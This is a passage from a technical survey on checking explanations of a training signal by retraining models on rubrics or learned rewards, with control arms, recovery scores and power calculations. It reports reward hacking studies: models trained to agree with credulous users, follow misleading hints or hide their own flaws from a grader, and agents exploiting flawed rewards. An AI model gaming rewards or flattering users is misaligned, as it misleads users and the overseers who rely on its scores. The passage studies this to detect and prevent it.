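Here f measures the behavior in a response (1 if the response accepts the premise, 0 if not). Cov is the covariance across responses to the same prompt, E averages over prompts, and κ depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. The tester needs only samples from the starting model and scores from both signals. Wang and colleagues used 16 responses to each of 200 prompts.

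In the earlier two-response example, the base model accepts the premise 20% of the time, and the score gap is 1 for the reward model and 0.6 for the judge. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.6 − 1), or −0.064, so the retrained model should accept the premise less often than the original. With κ set to 1/β, which is 2 here, the predicted gap is about 13 points. The exact solution gave 20, so the approximation gets the direction right but underestimates the size. Actual runs may also stop well short of the exact solution. In the runs of Wang and colleagues, κ was between 41 and 49 after 200 steps, while 1/β was 200.

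### The control arms

| Arm | Training signal | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Original, new seeds | The original signal | Differences that are only chance |
| Generic rubric | The same judge, told to "prefer the better answer" | The judge's own taste |
| Shuffled scores | The explanation's scores, dealt out at random among responses to the same prompt | Effects of training on anything |
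| Reversed rubric | The same judge, told to prefer the opposite | A judge that ignores its instructions |
| Prompt only | None; the explanation goes in the system prompt | A description that is too vague to act on |

New runs on the original signal establish the noise floor, which is how much behavior differs between runs that should match. The floor can be high. Under one reward in Bottman and Oblomkov's work, two runs that differed only in their seeds gave 76% and 35% honest answers at step 100. Even runs with the same seed can differ, as when one seed gave 85% and 89% at step 20 on two sets of machines. If the retrained model differs from the original no more than a second original run does, the test can't distinguish the retrained model from the original.

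The generic rubric is often the most informative control because a language model judge has preferences from its own training, and these may resemble the original signal's. Findeis and colleagues, for example, found that GPT-4o matched ordinary human choices about as well without a constitution as with one. The generic arm should use the same judge, scoring format and scale as the explanation arm. If the generic arm reaches the original model's level on some behavior, the tester can't tell from that behavior whether the explanation added anything, and needs to look at behaviors where the judge and the original signal disagree.

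Shuffling keeps the distribution of scores but breaks their link to what the responses contain. Any change that remains comes from the training process, and random rewards sometimes change a model. The control should have the same average reward as the real signal. Bottman and Oblomkov built such a control for their logic task, rewarding honest answers at random at the starting model's success rate. At one reward level, all four runs with random rewards collapsed into bluffing, while all four runs with the real checker ended mostly honest. A rubric written for a different reward model is a good control to run alongside the shuffled scores, because it is just as long and specific but should be wrong.

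The reversed rubric should push the behavior the other way, though probably not by the same amount. If a model accepts 20% of false premises, that rate can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. Wang and colleagues raised and cut the reward for formatting by equal amounts, and at one setting of β the response was 0.35 times the forecast for the increase and 1.27 times the forecast for the cut. If sycophancy goes up under both the explanation and its reverse, the judge is probably not following the text.

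Replacing a reward model with a judge also changes how responses are scored. To isolate the effect of their edits to a reward model, Wang and colleagues trained a placebo, a copy of the reward model fitted to its own scores with the same data and procedure as the edited copies. Their first placebo made responses longer (after 50 steps, 30% to 42% hit the length limit, depending on the starting model), so they had to change the recipe. In a retraining test, the tester can round the original signal's scores to the judge's scale, such as whole numbers from 1 to 10, and train a model on them. If this model also falls short of the one trained on the unrounded scores, coarse scoring explains some of the loss.

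### The explanation as a prompt

The easiest control to run needs no training. The tester rewords the explanation as an instruction, such as "Accept the user's premise and sound confident", puts it in the base model's system prompt, and measures the resulting behavior.

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested how much of what reinforcement learning teaches a prompt can reproduce. They used the model Qwen3-30B-A3B and three tasks whose rewards had a deliberate flaw:

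- Hinted MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, half of them with a hint that points to a wrong answer. On those, the reward pays for the hinted answer.
- In Targeted Sycophancy, users ask whether a delusional idea is true. The reward pays for agreeing with users whose history shows uncritical trust in AI, and for sensible answers to skeptical users.
- In Word Chain, the model links words through common phrases and must list possible flaws in its answer. A grader reads the list, so admitting flaws can lower the reward.

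They trained the model with reinforcement learning, using three seeds for each configuration. Separately, they kept the weights fixed and optimized the system prompt with GEPA. In this method, a second language model reads sample responses and their rewards and repeatedly rewrites the prompt. In two of the three tasks, no prompt fully matched the reward from training, but training needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model as GEPA did.

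The prompts often named the exploit. In Word Chain, whenever a model used the exploit, a judge checked whether it had been stated. For models that used it often, the judge found it stated in the prompt 93% of the time if the researchers had told GEPA to look for exploits, and 32% of the time in the one comparable run without that instruction. For models trained with reinforcement learning, the judge found it stated in their written reasoning only 1% of the time. People who labeled samples across the tasks agreed with the study's judges on 88% of items. An optimized prompt is therefore another possible source of explanations. Showing GEPA an already trained model's responses can help it find that model's strategy, and in Word Chain this raised the final reward by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

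A correct explanation can still fail as a prompt. In one version of Hinted MMLU, the hint was the model's own previous answer, and the optimized system prompt correctly described the strategy of repeating it. But the user's message included "Don't anchor on your previous response", and the model didn't reliably prioritize the system prompt over the user's message. When Biddulph and Carroll deleted that sentence, the reward rose from 0.69 to 0.87, and it reached 0.98 on the questions with hints.

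The opposite error is also possible. One prompt told the model to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", and the model began to validate delusions with pseudoscience, although that instruction doesn't mention agreeing with anyone. In an early version of Word Chain, the model rarely criticized itself under any prompt, so the optimized prompts didn't need to mention avoiding criticism. Similarly, a retraining test can't detect that an explanation omits a behavior if the base model already shows that behavior at the rewarded level.

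The prompt result is most useful alongside the training result. If the prompt raises sycophancy from 20% to 40% but training on the same explanation leaves it at 22%, the explanation describes the behavior well enough for the model to produce it, so the fault is more likely in the training run or the judge's scoring. If neither raises sycophancy, the explanation is the most likely problem. The training run is still needed when the prompt works, because a reward can also teach habits that the instruction doesn't mention.

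### The recovery score

The recovery score is the share of the original change in a behavior that the retrained model reproduces:

recovery = (E − B) / (O − B)

E is the rate of the behavior in the model trained on the explanation, B the rate in the base model, and O the rate in the original model. A score of 0 means no change from the base model, and 1 means the same rate as the original. A score of 1.3 isn't better than 1, since it means the retrained model overshot the original's rate. Unlike the Model-Fit ratio of Chen and colleagues, the score doesn't count what the base model already did.

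A second version puts G, the rate in the model trained on the generic rubric, in place of B:

adjusted recovery = (E − G) / (O − G)

The following numbers are invented for illustration:

| Model | Sycophantic answers |
|---|---|
| Base (B) | 20% |
| Original (O) | 44% |
| Trained on the explanation (E) | 38% |
| Trained on the generic rubric (G) | 35% |

Recovery is (38 − 20)/(44 − 20) = 18/24, or 0.75. However, the generic rubric alone raised sycophancy by 15 points, from 20 to 35, so adjusted recovery is (38 − 35)/(44 − 35) = 3/9, or 0.33. The explanation accounts for only a third of the sycophancy that the original signal added beyond the effect of the judge's default preferences.

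The adjustment can give a true explanation too little credit. If the original signal and the judge both favor confidence, an explanation that names confidence is true but scores low, because the generic arm already has the effect. It is best to report both scores along with the four rates. When O and G are close, the adjusted score divides by a small, noisy number, and the plain difference between E and G is easier to interpret.

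### How many runs each arm needs

In the invented example, the case for the explanation depends on the 3 points between 38% and 35%. Suppose repeated runs within an arm have a standard deviation of 3 points. The usual approximation for the number of runs per arm is

n ≈ 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ the difference to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. With σ and δ both equal to 3, n is 15.7, or about 16 runs per arm. Detecting the 24 points between the base and the original model takes only a few runs.

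With three runs per arm, the same formula gives a smallest detectable difference of about 7 points, but the true figure is higher because three runs give a poor estimate of σ. If their standard deviation is 3 points, the 95% interval for σ is about 1.6 to 19 points. With one run per arm, even a perfect explanation could easily get a recovery score of 0.75, because two runs on the same signal typically differ by about 4 points in this example and the retrained model is only 6 points below the original. With 16 runs per arm, the 95% interval for adjusted recovery is still roughly 0.13 to 0.54.

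Pairing the runs can reduce the number needed. Wang and colleagues used the same seed and prompt order for every arm that began from the same starting model, so those arms shared some of the random variation. If paired runs have a correlation of 0.5, eight pairs give the same precision as 16 unpaired runs per arm. More test prompts also help. With 400 prompts, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points from sampling alone, which is almost as large as the variation between runs in the example. Adding prompts also takes far less compute than adding training runs.

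Retraining still takes considerable compute, even for a small model. The 54 runs that tested the edits used about 770 GPU-hours, or 14 per run. At that rate, sixteen runs in each of four trained arms would take about 900 GPU-hours. A tester with enough compute for only three runs per arm should choose behaviors where the original and generic arms differ widely, and treat small differences as inconclusive.

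### Comparing more than one average

Two models can agree with users equally often on average but follow different rules. Suppose the original model agrees with 90% of trusting users and 10% of skeptical ones, as the reward in Targeted Sycophancy would encourage. With equal numbers of each, it agrees half the time. A retrained model that agrees with half of each group would get a perfect recovery score without having learned the rule at all. The tester should split results by any condition that the explanation mentions, and by a few that it doesn't.

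Training can also improve one measure while worsening another, so a run may look successful if only the first is checked. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a coding model to say whether programs had bugs. With a generous reward for finding bugs, the share of buggy programs it identified rose from 66% to 93%, but the share of correct programs it called correct fell from 80% to 45%.

Any list of named qualities will miss some side effects. Wang and colleagues measured how much the reward model's score dropped when they deleted each kind of formatting from a response, and used those drops to predict the effects of training. The predictions worked fairly well for headers and list markers but explained only 7% of the change in length. The forecast based on covariance explained 84%, because it used the whole difference between the two reward models' scores. An explanation that lists every feature a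 reward model rewards could fail in the same way. A retraining test should therefore measure length, formatting, refusals, factual accuracy and tone, even if the explanation names none of them.

The recovery score doesn't work for a behavior that the original training left unchanged, because O − B is zero, so the tester should report E − O instead. If the original model refuses 5% of requests, as the base model did, and the retrained model refuses 15%, the explanation or its judge has taught something that the original signal didn't. With 20 behaviors and a 5% significance level, chance alone is likely to produce about one false alarm, so the tester should name a few primary behaviors in the plan and correct for the number of tests on the rest.

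Rare cases need their own prompts because a behavior that appears in 1% of conversations can barely change an average, however serious it is. If the original model gives dangerous medical advice when a user claims to be a doctor, the test set needs several hundred prompts in which a user makes that claim. Even if 300 attempts produce no bad answers, the result only shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%.

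Shifted prompts, which differ from those used in training, help show whether the retrained model has learned a general rule or only matches the original model on familiar cases. If the training prompts were history questions with false premises, the shifted set could include false claims about the user's own code, or premises the user states tentatively. All the arms should answer these prompts, because the base and generic models' behavior may change on them too. The original model is still the standard for comparison. If its sycophancy doesn't carry over to code, a retrained model that is sycophantic about code has learned too broad a rule.

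Finally, a judge that wasn't used in training should also measure the result. The training judge's score will usually rise during training, sometimes because the model has learned to exploit that judge's errors. Bansal and colleagues had two judges from other model families rate the final answers without seeing the rubric. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average rating rose slightly, from 0.743 without the rubric in the reward to about 0.755 with it.

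## Retraining on a learned or distilled reward

Researchers ran this kind of test on learned rewards years before anyone retrained a language model from a written rubric. They trained a reward model on preferences, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The frozen reward model takes the place of the explanation because it represents what the preferences reward, though not in a form anyone can read. Most of these experiments use games and simulated robots for which the researchers know the true score, so they can see when training on a learned reward produces the wrong behavior.

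### New agents on frozen rewards

The usual method is to train an agent and a reward model together. The agent acts, a person or a program compares short clips of its behavior, the reward model learns from the comparisons, and the agent trains further on the updated reward. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used this method on nine video games. In most runs, a program with access to the game score made the comparisons.

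They then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents trained jointly with a reward model, even though a fixed reward model should be easier to learn from than one that is still changing. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those games, the reward model's score rose while the game score fell, because the agents had found behavior that the reward model overrated. In joint training, such behavior soon appears in the clips, gets unfavorable labels and stops earning reward.

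In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) study whether a learned reward model can be used to train a new agent. They call the agent trained alongside the reward model the sampler, because it produces the clips the reward model learns from, and the new agent the relearner. A relearning failure occurs when the sampler behaves well but the relearner, trained on the same reward, doesn't.

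Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forward with little effort. A program made 2,000 comparisons between 50-step clips, following the true reward with some random error. The team varied how long the sampler trained during reward learning, from 1 million to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each training length, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each resulting reward, giving 50 relearners per length. The relearners used the same algorithm and settings as the sampler.

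With larger budgets, the samplers earned more true reward and the relearners earned less. Anyone who judged the learned rewards by how well their samplers did would have picked the ones that were worst for training new agents.

The likely reason is that a sampler trained for 8 million steps soon runs well, so most of its comparisons are between clips of two good runs. With 1 million steps, the clips cover the whole range from flailing to running. A relearner starts with random weights and flails, which is the behavior that reward models from longer sampler training had the least data on. McKinney and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis. In a simple 10-by-10 grid, however, longer sampler training didn't make relearning worse, even though a standard measure of the distance between the learned and true rewards eventually rose.

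A written explanation can have the same weakness. If a tester fits it only to pairs of answers from a finished model, it may rank good answers well but do badly on the answers a base model writes at the start of training. Chen and colleagues probably reduced this risk by fitting their objectives to checkpoints from different points in the training run.

### Errors where the first agent never went

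A second experiment by McKinney and colleagues shows a relearning failure in a setting simple enough to inspect. The environment is a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. The team calculated the policy that each learned reward favors instead of training the relearners by trial and error, so a bad result couldn't come from a failed training run.

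With a single network as the reward model, some relearners did much better than their samplers and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the team switched to an ensemble that averaged five networks, each trained on a different resampling of the comparisons, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with either design, so their results did not reveal the difference.

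The samplers had spent most of their time in the inside room, so few comparisons covered the outside one. The single network's scores there were close to guesses, and in some runs a cell outside scored higher than any cell inside. A relearner that maximizes the score goes to that cell. Averaging the scores of five networks helps because they seldom make the same large error on the same cell. McKinney and colleagues warn that what helps in small environments may not help in large ones.

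### Repaired rewards

A more recent paper, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), uses retraining as a routine check. Its method starts from a reward that a person wrote and an agent exploits. In one example, self-driving vehicles are rewarded for the average speed on a highway, and the trained vehicles block the on-ramp so that nobody can merge and slow the traffic down. The method keeps the written reward and learns a correction to it by comparing the exploiting agent's behavior with that of a reference policy.

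They then trained new policies on the repaired rewards because of McKinney and colleagues' findings, using three different random seeds. They did this for highway traffic, pandemic lockdown rules, and insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes. In all three settings, the new policies came close to the best achievable performance under the true reward.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained the new policies for more steps than the repair had used. Performance held up in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task, but it eventually got worse in glucose monitoring. They therefore suggest training a new policy for the same number of steps as the repair. That is sensible advice for someone who wants a working insulin controller, but the later decline matters when testing whether the reward is right, because it means the reward is wrong about behavior that agents reach only with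 more training. A tester with compute left over after the planned comparison should therefore keep training both models.

### Different rewards, nearly the same behavior

Conversely, a learned reward can be plainly wrong and still train a good policy. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, studied a small grid in which the goal appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal and 0 otherwise. They trained a reward model to predict this reward from images of an expert's play, then examined which pixels affected its output.

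The reward model had instead learned to output 0 if a goal is visible and 1 if not. During normal play this gives the right answer, because the agent hides the goal by standing on it. Hand-made images confirmed the rule. When the team deleted the goal, the output was close to 1, though the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second goal, the output was close to 0, though the agent was standing on the first.

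They then built a version of the environment with goals in both corners. One goal is always visible there, so the learned reward never gets near 1. It is about 0 when the agent reaches a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a goal still scores higher than anything else the agent can do. In both environments, policies trained on the learned reward earned almost exactly the same true return as policies trained on the true reward.

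The explanations "it rewards reaching the goal" and "it rewards having no goal in view" would therefore both pass a retraining test in these two grids. Michaud and colleagues describe an environment that would separate them, with an object that removes all the goals when the agent touches it. An agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to that object. Shifted prompts serve the same purpose in a test on a language model, and they work best when the tester designs them around a specific rival explanation.

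Results from two Atari games show that the outcome of retraining is hard to predict from a reward model's outputs. Both reward models were trained on images that included the score display. The Seaquest model relied on the display, and its outputs became far noisier when it was removed, while the Breakout model's outputs hardly changed. The returns below are in true game reward, and the last column is the ratio of the two columns before it.

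| Game | Score display | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the learned reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

The ratio rose in Seaquest, even though the noisier outputs would lead one to expect a collapse. Without a measure of spread between runs, these differences are only suggestive. The learned rewards also did much worse than the true ones throughout, so the near-perfect match in the grids does not hold generally.

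### Changes to a reward that leave the policy alone

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which changes to a reward cannot affect the trained policy. A reward is partially identifiable if even unlimited data narrows it down only to a group of candidates. This ambiguity is harmless if every candidate trains the same policy.

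The best-known harmless change is potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by taking action a:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount rate, which makes later rewards count for less. The agent gains something by moving to a state with a higher Φ and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole episode the extra terms cancel, except for −Φ at the starting state, which the agent can't influence. (Φ is zero in any state that ends the episode.)

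A language model's states are the prompt and the text it has written so far. Shaping can move credit from the last sentence of a response to the first, but it changes the total reward only by a constant that depends on the prompt, which Z(x) absorbs.

Multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged if the best policy is the one with the highest reward. With a KL penalty, scaling changes the best policy, because doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β. In the earlier two-response example, doubling response A's score from 1 to 2 raises its probability after training from 65% to 93%. Skalse and colleagues prove that scaling can also change the best policy under a close relative of the KL penalty, a bonus for keeping the policy random.

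Another kind of change to a reward is harmless in one environment but can be harmful in a different one. Suppose an action flips a fair coin. One reward gives 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and another gives the reverse. Both average 0.5, so they train the same policy. In an environment where the coin always lands heads, the first gives 1 for the action and the second gives 0. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a reward may depend on the outcome of an action, data from one environment can leave the reward essentially unconstrained wherever outcomes in another environment have different probabilities. This kind of chance doesn't arise for a chatbot that writes a single reply, but it does for a model that searches the web or runs code. For such a model, a match with one set of tools is weak evidence of a match with another.

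Their results on comparisons show that a judge who always picks the better option reveals only the order of the rewards. If the judge makes mistakes more often when the options are close, the error rate reveals how far apart the rewards are. Noisy comparisons can therefore contain more information than perfect ones, provided that the noise follows a known rule and there is plenty of data, but an agreement figure discards this extra information.

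### Why agreement on sampled pairs doesn't settle the outcome

There is a case in which closeness between two rewards does guarantee closeness between the trained models. Suppose that r₁ and r₂ never differ by more than ε, for any response to any prompt. Each reward has its own exact solution, π₁ or π₂, and dividing one by the other gives

log(π₁(y|x) / π₂(y|x)) = (r₁(x, y) − r₂(x, y))/β − log(Z₁(x)/Z₂(x))

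The first term on the right is at most ε/β in size. Z₁ and Z₂ are sums over the same responses with the same base probabilities, and each term in one sum is within a factor of exp(ε/β) of its counterpart in the other. The sums are therefore within that factor too, so the second term is also at most ε/β. The log-ratio can't exceed 2ε/β for any response, and the KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, so

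KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) ≤ 2ε/β

If β is 0.5 and the rewards never differ by more than 0.05, the divergence is at most 0.2, and no response's probability differs between the two models by more than about 22%. The bound is often loose. In the two-response example, where the judge scored response A 0.4 too low, the bound is 1.6 but the actual divergence is about 0.08. The bound also guarantees very little when β is small. Wang and colleagues trained with a β of 0.005, where a reward difference of 0.05 allows a divergence of 20.

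The more serious limitation is the word "never". No sample of pairs can show that two rewards are close on every response, and a single exception can be enough. Suppose the original signal scores all responses to a prompt equally, and the learned reward does too, except that it overrates one strange kind of response by 15β. The base model writes that kind of response once in a million times. Training on the learned reward multiplies its weight by e¹⁵, or about 3.27 million:

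0.000001 × 3,270,000 = 3.27

The other responses together keep a weight of almost exactly 1, so the strange response ends up with a probability of 3.27/4.27, or about 77%. Under the original signal, it would have stayed at one in a million.

A tester who draws 10,000 pairs from the base model sees 20,000 responses, and there is about a 2% chance that any of them is of the strange kind. One such response could change the agreement figure by at most 0.01 percentage points. The tester would almost certainly find nothing wrong with a reward whose optimal policy gives the strange response three times out of four.

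All else equal, a response with base probability p reaches a probability of 50% if the reward overrates it by β · ln(1/p), which is 13.8β for a one-in-a-million response. Whether such an error is plausible depends on β and the range of the scores. A judge that scores between 0 and 1 can't overrate anything by more than 1. When β is 0.5, that is only 2β, and the one-in-a-million response would stay below one in 100,000. When β is 0.005, an error of 15β is just 0.075, which many judges would make by accident.

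Actual training runs are less extreme than the exact solution, since a model can't be rewarded for a response it never writes. A run that samples 100,000 responses has roughly a 10% chance of sampling a one-in-a-million response while the model still writes it at the base rate. But training can also reach such responses in steps, if slightly strange responses earn slightly more reward and become common enough to lead to stranger ones. So it helps to sample responses from the retrained model during the run and score them with the original signal as well. If the two scores diverge, part of the explanation is wrong in a way that samples from the base model were unlikely to reveal.

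### Tests on language models

Few published studies have retrained a language model on a learned reward to judge that reward. Most use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behavior. Beigi and colleagues, for example, inferred one by comparing a trained model's responses with the base model's. A group at Imperial College London did much of this work, mostly on small models and on one behavior, toxic language.

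Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, against a toxicity classifier. They inferred a reward from the results and used it for another round of training. The table shows the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts, averaged over 15 seeds where training was repeated.

| Model | Before training | Original reward | Inferred reward | Inferred reward, poor case |
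|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 16.5% |
| 410M | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

The recovery scores are 1.10 for the smaller model and 0.91 for the larger. The larger model's score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the original training had lowered toxicity by only 1.5 points, which left little to reproduce. The last column comes from rewards inferred after the original training had gone badly. It is a useful control because it shows that further training did not reduce toxicity with just any reward.

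Joselowitz and colleagues fitted the reward to pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences, so they had chosen in advance which quality to look for. A tester who didn't know what the original signal rewarded couldn't have built those pairs. The researchers also found many rewards that fitted about equally well. Some gave large penalties to toxic text and others gave large bonuses to harmless text, a difference that classification accuracy doesn't measure.

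In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) address this ambiguity by estimating a distribution of plausible rewards. They divide the response pairs into five rounds, each of which narrows the distribution from the previous round. They then retrain the starting model on the distribution's average reward and compare this with training on the true reward, a toxicity classifier. Over five runs with Llama-3.2-1B, the rewards from rounds two to five produced training curves and toxicity reductions close to those of the true reward.

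The model retrained on the first-round reward lost the topic, repeated itself and broke off, with continuations such as "Edit.And....", and it ended up more toxic than the models trained on the later rewards. In a separate comparison, fitting the reward in a single round gave accuracy similar to that of the five-round method but left a far wider range of rewards plausible. Accuracy alone would probably not have warned a tester about the first-round reward. Bou and colleagues treat retraining as an optional last stage of an audit, but here it clearly showed the difference between the rewards. The continuations were only about 20 tokens long, so the result may not extend to full answers.

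A related method puts extra emphasis on the pairs that an inferred reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) reports that retraining on the resulting reward reduced toxicity more effectively than retraining on a reward from the standard method. As with HalfCheetah, the choice of comparisons seems to matter a good deal.

A distilled reward model, a network trained to copy another reward model's scores, can teach something different from the original even when it is a close copy. The first placebo of Wang and colleagues did this when it made responses longer.

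Passing the test is also less impressive for some learned rewards than for others. Rearranging the exact solution gives a reward that is certain to pass:

r(x, y) = β · log(π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt

Training the base model to the optimum on this reward reproduces the original model π\* by construction, because the reward contains the original model's probabilities. The match therefore doesn't show why that model prefers one response to another. Beigi and colleagues note that direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model, yields an implicit reward of this kind. They built a separate reward network instead, so that they could analyze it for the features that drive its scores. A match is more informative when the reward is much simpler than the model it reproduces, as with the weighted sums of fixed text features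 that Joselowitz and colleagues and Bou and colleagues used. A short written rubric is even simpler, and a person can read it.

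## Retraining on a rubric

Many groups now train language models on written rubrics, mostly in fields such as medicine, where no program can check an answer. The rubric supplies the reward, as it would in a retraining test, so these runs show how a sensible rubric can teach a model something nobody wrote in it. But most of the rubrics' writers wanted to improve a model rather than explain an earlier training signal, which limits what the results show about explanations.

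### From criteria to a score

The usual reward is the weighted sum described earlier, with a yes-or-no verdict from the judge on each criterion:

score = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total of the positive weights)

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, give part of a rubric from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The user has a sore neck from leaning over a phone and wants to fix their posture. Three of the criteria are:

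- +9 for direct instructions on relieving the strain and improving posture
- +6 for advice to text less and call more
- −5 if the response doesn't advise seeking professional help if symptoms such as numbness develop

If these were the whole rubric, the positive weights would add up to 15. A response with the posture advice and the tip about calling but no warning would score (9 + 6 − 5)/15, or 0.67. A response with the posture advice and the warning but no tip would score 9/15, or 0.60. Each criterion is reasonable on its own, but together they make the tip worth more than the warning.

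Much of this work starts from *Rubrics as Rewards* by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025). They had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, guided by a reference answer. Each rubric had 7 to 20 criteria, labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the rubrics in two ways. In explicit aggregation, a judge checked each criterion separately, and a formula combined the results using fixed weights, such as 1.0 for essential criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. In implicit aggregation, the judge read the whole list and gave the response one rating from 1 to 10.

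Implicit aggregation did best overall. Compared with a model trained on the same judge's ratings without a rubric, it achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than the question-specific rubrics.

### Usefulness and fidelity

A rubric is useful if training on it improves a model by some independent measure, and faithful if training on it produces the same behavior as training on the original signal. If a reward model favors sycophancy, a faithful rubric for it will make a model worse. A rubric that corrects the reward model's mistakes may produce a better model than the reward model would, but it is a bad explanation of the reward model.

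One comparison by Gunjal and colleagues comes close to a test of fidelity. They trained models on HealthBench questions with human-written rubrics, generated rubrics, or plain ratings without a rubric, then tested them on 1,000 other questions. Models trained with the human rubrics scored 34.8%, those trained with the generated rubrics 35.9%, and those trained with plain ratings 23.9%. If the human rubrics count as the original signal and the plain ratings as the generic arm, adjusted recovery is (35.9 − 23.9)/(34.8 − 23.9), or 1.10. But this measures only recovery of a benchmark score, and two models can both reach 35% by meeting different criteria. The generated rubrics also came from reference answers, not from a study of what the human rubrics reward.

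Two later methods improve generated rubrics before any training. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) add criteria one at a time and test each on example responses. A language model writes a response that meets the new criterion, then edits it to violate the criterion. It also writes the best response it can that violates the criterion, then edits it to comply. The criterion stays only if a comparison model ranks the compliant version higher in both pairs. This removes requirements such as checking multiple-choice options in two separate steps, because a good answer can check them all in one.

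*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RubricArmor, a method for finding and fixing flaws in a rubric. One model looks for responses that earn full marks despite a serious defect, such as an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. Another model then revises the rubric to catch the defect.

Both groups trained three small Qwen models on their rubrics and had GPT-4.1 judge the results on three general benchmarks. Each method beat all the other rubric generators in 13 of 15 comparisons. Training with *Rubrics on Trial* raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 29.1% to 38.5%, while training on rubrics that a language model wrote in one go raised it to 31.9%. These results are good evidence that the rubrics are useful, but not that they are faithful, because neither study had an original signal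 for the rubrics to reproduce.

To make such a study a fidelity test, the researchers would choose a reward model, fit the rubrics to its scores, and train the same base model twice, once on the rubrics and once directly on the reward model. They would then compare how the two trained models behave, including behavior that doesn't affect any benchmark score.

The attack from *Rubric Armor* could help with the fitting if the tester redirected it to find responses that the rubric and the original signal score very differently. The tester would then revise the rubric so that its scores match the signal's.

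*Rubrics on Trial* also tests how well a language model can judge a rubric's effects from its text. The researchers added a plausible but harmful criterion to standard rubrics and asked a model which version was better. With HealthBench rubrics, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose correctly 40% of the time from the text alone and 91% of the time when it compared responses written to fit each version. A model retrained on an explanation that reads well may therefore still learn something bad.

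Testers can preview the effect of training on a rubric by sampling responses from the base model and keeping those that meet every criterion, a shortcut that Yang, Pan and colleagues use in their method. They prove that the preview is exact if training makes every response satisfy the rubric while changing the base model as little as possible. Actual training runs do neither perfectly, but the preview takes little compute. If the kept responses show none of the expected behavior, the explanation probably needs work before a full training run.

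### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

Reward hacking means getting a high score without the quality the score was meant to measure. With a rubric, this can happen because the judge credits criteria that a response doesn't meet, or because the response meets the criteria and is still bad. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured these two causes separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

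They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on rubrics for medical and scientific questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) scoring its responses. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, scored the same responses on the same rubrics. Any gap between the training judge's scores and the panel's therefore had to come from how they applied the rubrics.

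Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the training judge's newly credited criteria, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. HealthBench scores fitted this pattern. The medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge kept its gain.

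The errors fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the response never stated. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Compound criteria are therefore a risk with any judge. For example, a judge applying "Prefer the answer that accepts the user's premise and sounds confident" may give full credit for confidence alone. Before training, a tester should split this into two criteria and state how they combine.

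Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the partly trained model write responses with the rubric in its system prompt, then measured the probability the same model assigned to those responses without the rubric. This measure's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97 in all four main runs. With the weak judge, the measure stopped improving partway through training while the training judge's score kept rising.

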